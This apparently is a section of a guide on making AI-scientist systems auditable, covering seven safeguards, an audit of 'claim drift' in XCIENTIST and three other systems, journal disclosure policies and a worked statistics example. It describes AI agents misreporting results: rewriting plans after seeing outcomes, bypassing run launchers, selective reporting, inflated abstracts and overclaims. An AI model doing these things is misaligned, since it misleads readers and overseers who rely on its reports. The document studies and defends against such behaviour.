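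The seven steps below control the material the model works from and what it can write. They are listed in the order someone building or supervising an AI scientist system would carry them out.

### 1. Fix the main comparison before the runs

Before running any experiments, the system writes a short plan that names the method, baseline, dataset, metric, number of seeds, amount of tuning each method will get, and the result that would count as an improvement. If the system later changes its goal or makes a secondary metric the main one, a reader can see the change by comparing the paper with the plan.

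The plan takes little time to write, and it stops the system from presenting an unexpected result as its main finding. The system can still report that result as unplanned and test it on new data.

A vague plan, such as "evaluate on standard benchmarks", rules out almost nothing, and an agent may rewrite even a precise plan after seeing the results. A form with compulsory fields helps with vagueness, and storing the plan where the agent can't edit it prevents rewriting. Later steps also have to use the plan. Claude Fable 5 checked its runs against its launch script instead.

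### 2. Record every run

The agent should start experiments only through a launcher, a small program that numbers each run and saves its code version, settings, seed and data files before the run begins. When the run ends, the launcher adds the result, or the error message if the run crashed. Anyone can then count the runs behind a reported score, which makes selective reporting easy to detect.

This takes some programming and disk space. It fails if the agent bypasses the launcher by running a script directly. A supervisor can check for this by comparing the log with the machines' computing time, since hours that no recorded run accounts for suggest missing runs.

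### 3. Generate tables and captions from the result files

An ordinary program should calculate the means and spreads and put them into the tables, figures and captions. A caption template might read "Mean of N runs; error bars show one standard deviation", and the program would count N from the results file. In the text, the writing model inserts a reference such as "new method, mean accuracy", and the program replaces it with the current value. This prevents most misattributed numbers and invented error bars, and rerunning an experiment updates the abstract as well as the table.

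Someone has to write a template for each kind of result, which is slow when experiments differ a lot. A mistake in the program will also affect every table and sentence, so the paper will be consistent but wrong. A builder can catch some of these mistakes by running the program on a small file whose correct answers are known.

### 4. Link each claim to its evidence

Before drafting the paper, the system lists the claims the paper will make. Each entry names the files and rows that support the claim, what they compare, and the conditions they cover. The system leaves out any claim that isn't on the list, and if a claim is about one dataset, it states that limit wherever the claim appears.

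This is probably the most laborious step. A link may not support its claim, because it may lead to the right number in the wrong row or to another sentence in the same paper. Software can check some links, but the numerical claim checker described earlier failed to certify many sound numbers, so a person has to check the numbers it rejects.

### XCIENTIST and claim drift

A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built XCIENTIST, an AI scientist system, around links of this kind. The September 2026 version of *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* describes the system.

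XCIENTIST starts from an *evidence graph*, a database extracted from about 50,000 computer science papers. It has 385,000 entries for methods, baselines and datasets, with 1.15 million connections between them. It also stores passages from the source papers word for word. The system consults the graph when it proposes an idea and again when it plans the test, so an auditor can separate what a cited paper found from what the system inferred.

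*Validation contracts* govern the experiments. Each contract lists the inputs, the folders that a worker agent may change, the outputs it must produce and the conditions for passing. A second agent, the validator, inspects the output files instead of accepting a written assurance that the work is finished, and sends failed work back. The code must let each component be switched off or replaced, and the plan must contain one ablation per component. If the system runs out of attempts, it records that it stopped early.

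The team defines *claim drift* as an unresolved mismatch between a claim that the system presents as supported and the evidence it cites for that claim. Three kinds of link can break:

- **Evidence to idea:** the cited source found what the system attributes to it, under the same conditions.
- **Idea to implementation:** the code that ran is the method the system describes.
- **Experiment to claim:** the completed experiments support the claim's scope, certainty and explanation.

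A claim can drift from its evidence if even one link between them breaks. Changing the plan doesn't cause drift if the claims change to match. In one project, XCIENTIST's plan was to add a correction to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but its first program replaced the model altogether and performed worse. Reporting that result as a test of the correction would have been drift. Later versions restored the original model and changed only the correction.

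The developers audited XCIENTIST and three other systems: EvoScientist, InternAgent-1.5 and the second AI Scientist. The audit covered research on memory for language-model agents, traffic forecasting, and neural networks that solve heat equations. A language model extracted each system's main claims and searched that system's records for support. The *audit claim drift rate* is the number of confirmed mismatches plus the number of unverifiable claims, divided by the number of claims that needed support from the records.

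With three areas and three kinds of link, each system has nine rates. XCIENTIST's ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, and the other systems' from 10% to 100%. XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine comparisons. The table adds up the counts behind them, and a claim appears more than once if it needed several kinds of link:

| System | Links checked | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Both together | Confirmed mismatches after a wider search |
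|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 8% | 4 (1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 51% | 9 (8%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 64% | 16 (14%) |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 48% | 23 (19%) |

The headline rates mostly measure record-keeping. In the first audit, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same share of confirmed mismatches, just under 1%. The developers then gave GPT-6 Astra web access and had it look for more evidence on all 198 unverifiable links. It confirmed one more mismatch for XCIENTIST and 34 for the other three systems. This is better evidence that XCIENTIST's claims were also more accurate. However, when people reviewed 20 selected records, they changed six of the automated labels, all to "supported".

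The developers judged their own system by links they had designed it to record. The systems also made different claims, and the audit can't separate the effect of the contracts from that of the evidence graph. It offers even less evidence about overclaiming, which falls under the third kind of link. The first audit confirmed one mismatch among XCIENTIST's 137 links of this kind and six among the other systems' 171, a difference that could easily be chance.

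The project records do show how such links can limit a claim. XCIENTIST's memory system raised an answer-quality score from 0.306 to 0.391 and used 64% less text per question. Some components had no matched ablations, so the conclusion attributed the gain only to the system as a whole. On the heat equations, the final method had the lowest errors on two of the three benchmarks. On the third, its error was 0.151, compared with 0.007 for an existing method, and the conclusion claimed an advantage only on the first two.

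In XCIENTIST, the report writer describes each figure in a text file, including its "key message", and an image generator draws the figure from that description. The figures planned in the team's worked example include a chart of experimental results. The system scores figures on the clarity of the description, position, fit with the content and uniqueness, but none of these criteria requires checking the plotted values against the result file. Drawing the chart with a script that reads the result file would be safer.

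### 5. Write the abstract last

The system should write the title, abstract and conclusion from the finished list of claims, without access to the original proposal. Otherwise it may copy a gain predicted in the proposal.

Writing the abstract last adds almost no work, although the system must rewrite it after every change to the results. The main danger is that the model will drop the limits on the claims as it shortens the text. The builder can require each sentence of the abstract to match an entry in the list, and require the main result to appear with its dataset, number of runs and interval. The system also should not generate many abstracts and keep the one an automated reviewer scores highest, since that can select for inflated wording.

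### 6. Have a separate checker try to refute each claim

A checker is more useful if it works out how each claim could be wrong and runs a test that would reveal the mistake, because a checker that only looks for support will often find some. It might retrain both methods with new seeds, tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method, or apply Eulig's check of an explanation under changed conditions. The checker needs the run records and should preferably use a different model from the writer. This step can expose lucky results, weak baselines and wrong explanations that the earlier steps would record faithfully.

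Fa and Culjak make the general case for using agents this way. They compare data analysis with programming, where a faulty program fails its tests and each failure rules something out. An agent analysing a fixed dataset has no such test, so it can keep changing the analysis, and each version adds another plausible account of the same data. They propose a "falsification-first standard", under which a result is incomplete until it includes the best attempt to refute it. They would treat such a finding as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. They also want publishers to require an analysis package that reviewers can run, and to encourage reviewers to use agents to try to refute the main claim.

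The argument is mainly about biology and medicine, where an agent can't usually run a new experiment. The checker's job is easier in machine learning because experiments are programs, and a run with a new seed produces new evidence.

In Fa and Culjak's demonstration, each agent reached the conclusion it was asked for, so a checker instructed to refute a claim might reject it even if it is true. Suppose a method is better, and each repeat of the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting this. The chance that at least one of five repeats misses the improvement is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The checker therefore has to choose its tests in advance and combine all their results, instead of reporting only the most damaging one.

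Trying to refute a claim takes a lot of computing, since repeating the main comparison once doubles the computation it requires. The writer may also respond to objections only by adding caveats, so a supervisor should be ready to order a better experiment or drop the claim.

### 7. Publish the records

The system should release the plan, the run log, the code, the result files, the list of claims and the checker's report along with the paper, so that outsiders can look for selective reporting. Luo and colleagues also urge developers to test their own systems for the faults they studied and to release the systems' code.

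Large files are expensive to store, and privacy rules or licences may prevent the release of some data. Published records can also be incomplete, and they may go unread. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss misconduct that leaves no trace in the logs.

### What conferences and journals require

Most current rules concern whether authors used AI, and few call for the records needed to check the claims. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined 65 leading computer science conferences and found that 35 had disclosure policies. Four major professional societies also had policies, but none specified what details a disclosure should contain.

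Authors' disclosures of AI use often omit important information. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026, but 77% of these did not state that the authors took responsibility for the AI-assisted work. Authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code, whereas the 109 researchers the team surveyed thought disclosure was more necessary for research design and for work with little human involvement.

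ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, for the 2027 conference, requires every paper to have a section on AI use. Authors must disclose AI help with proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting results. The policy only recommends disclosing help with drafting text and creating figures. If a language model produces a substantial falsehood or misrepresentation, ICLR treats it as an ethics violation by the authors and may reject the paper without review. For 2026, ICLR already prohibited misleading claims and misrepresented results, whether or not the authors used a language model.

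Venues for machine-written papers ask for more:

- CAISc 2026's *Call For Papers* requires checklists on the AI models and their autonomy, on human intervention, and on the information needed to replicate the work.
- AutoResearch 2026's *Workshop on End-to-End Autonomous Scientific Research with Robot and AI Scientists*, a proposal for a NeurIPS workshop, would require logs, code and prompts for AI-led papers.
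- Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page has columns for the degree of AI involvement at each research stage and for the result of an automated code audit.

An audit of the code doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check a paper's claims, as FabScore's results for the accepted Agents4Science papers showed.

ICLR's policy and the calls from CAISc and AutoResearch do not require authors to report negative results. Complete logs would reveal failed runs, but a paper could follow all three sets of rules and still omit the failed runs from its abstract.

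Some venues restrict machine-written text or penalise unchecked output. NeurIPS (2026) requires papers in its position-paper track to be substantially human-written. The preprint server arXiv can suspend authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. According to CERN Courier (2026), such evidence includes invented references and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. The rule also covers misleading content, but Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports doubts that arXiv can enforce it at scale. Overclaims will be especially hard to police this way, since a well-written exaggeration contains no such clear sign that the output went unchecked.

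One journal policy, quoted in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading in the Age of AI*, allows editors to request an author's prompts and outputs after a paper is submitted. The journal may reject or retract the paper if the author can't provide the outputs.

### The five-seed example from plan to abstract

For the invented image classifier, the plan might read: "We will tune both methods equally and compare their mean accuracy on the full test set over seeds 1 to 5. We will claim an improvement only if the 95% Welch interval for the difference is entirely above zero." If both methods have the baseline's standard deviation of 0.52, this plan has about an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.1 points.

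The launcher records ten runs, and a program calculates the means, 71.6% and 71.5%, and an interval of −1.8 to 2.0 points for their difference. The interval includes zero, so the paper can't claim an improvement. The new method's results also varied three times as much as was assumed in the plan, so the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if it was about 2.6 points or more.

Suppose a draft states that the new method was "slightly more accurate". The checker leaves out one run at a time to see whether the advantage depends on a single score. Without seed 2, the new method's mean drops to 71.0%, below the baseline's 71.5%. The new method also scored lower than the baseline with three of the five seeds. The system removes the sentence and keeps the two means.

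The supervisor could order more runs at this point, but would have to set their number in advance and report all of them. Adding runs until the interval excludes zero would produce false positives more than 5% of the time.

With no further runs, an honest title would be:

> A new training method for image classifiers: no clear accuracy gain in five runs on one dataset

The figure description would define every mark:

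> The plot shows test accuracy (%) in all ten runs of the main comparison, five with the new method and five with the baseline. Each dot is one run. Horizontal lines mark the means, 71.6% for the new method and 71.5% for the baseline. The vertical axis runs from 70% to 74%.

The system would then write the abstract:

> We tested whether a new training method makes an image classifier more accurate. We fixed the comparison, the metric and the number of runs in advance. Over five runs of each method on one dataset, mean accuracy was 71.6% with the new method and 71.5% with the baseline, a difference of 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 2.0). These runs do not show which method is more accurate. Scores varied more than we had expected, and the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 2.6 points or more, so it may have missed a smaller one. We provide the plan, the code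 and the records of all ten runs.
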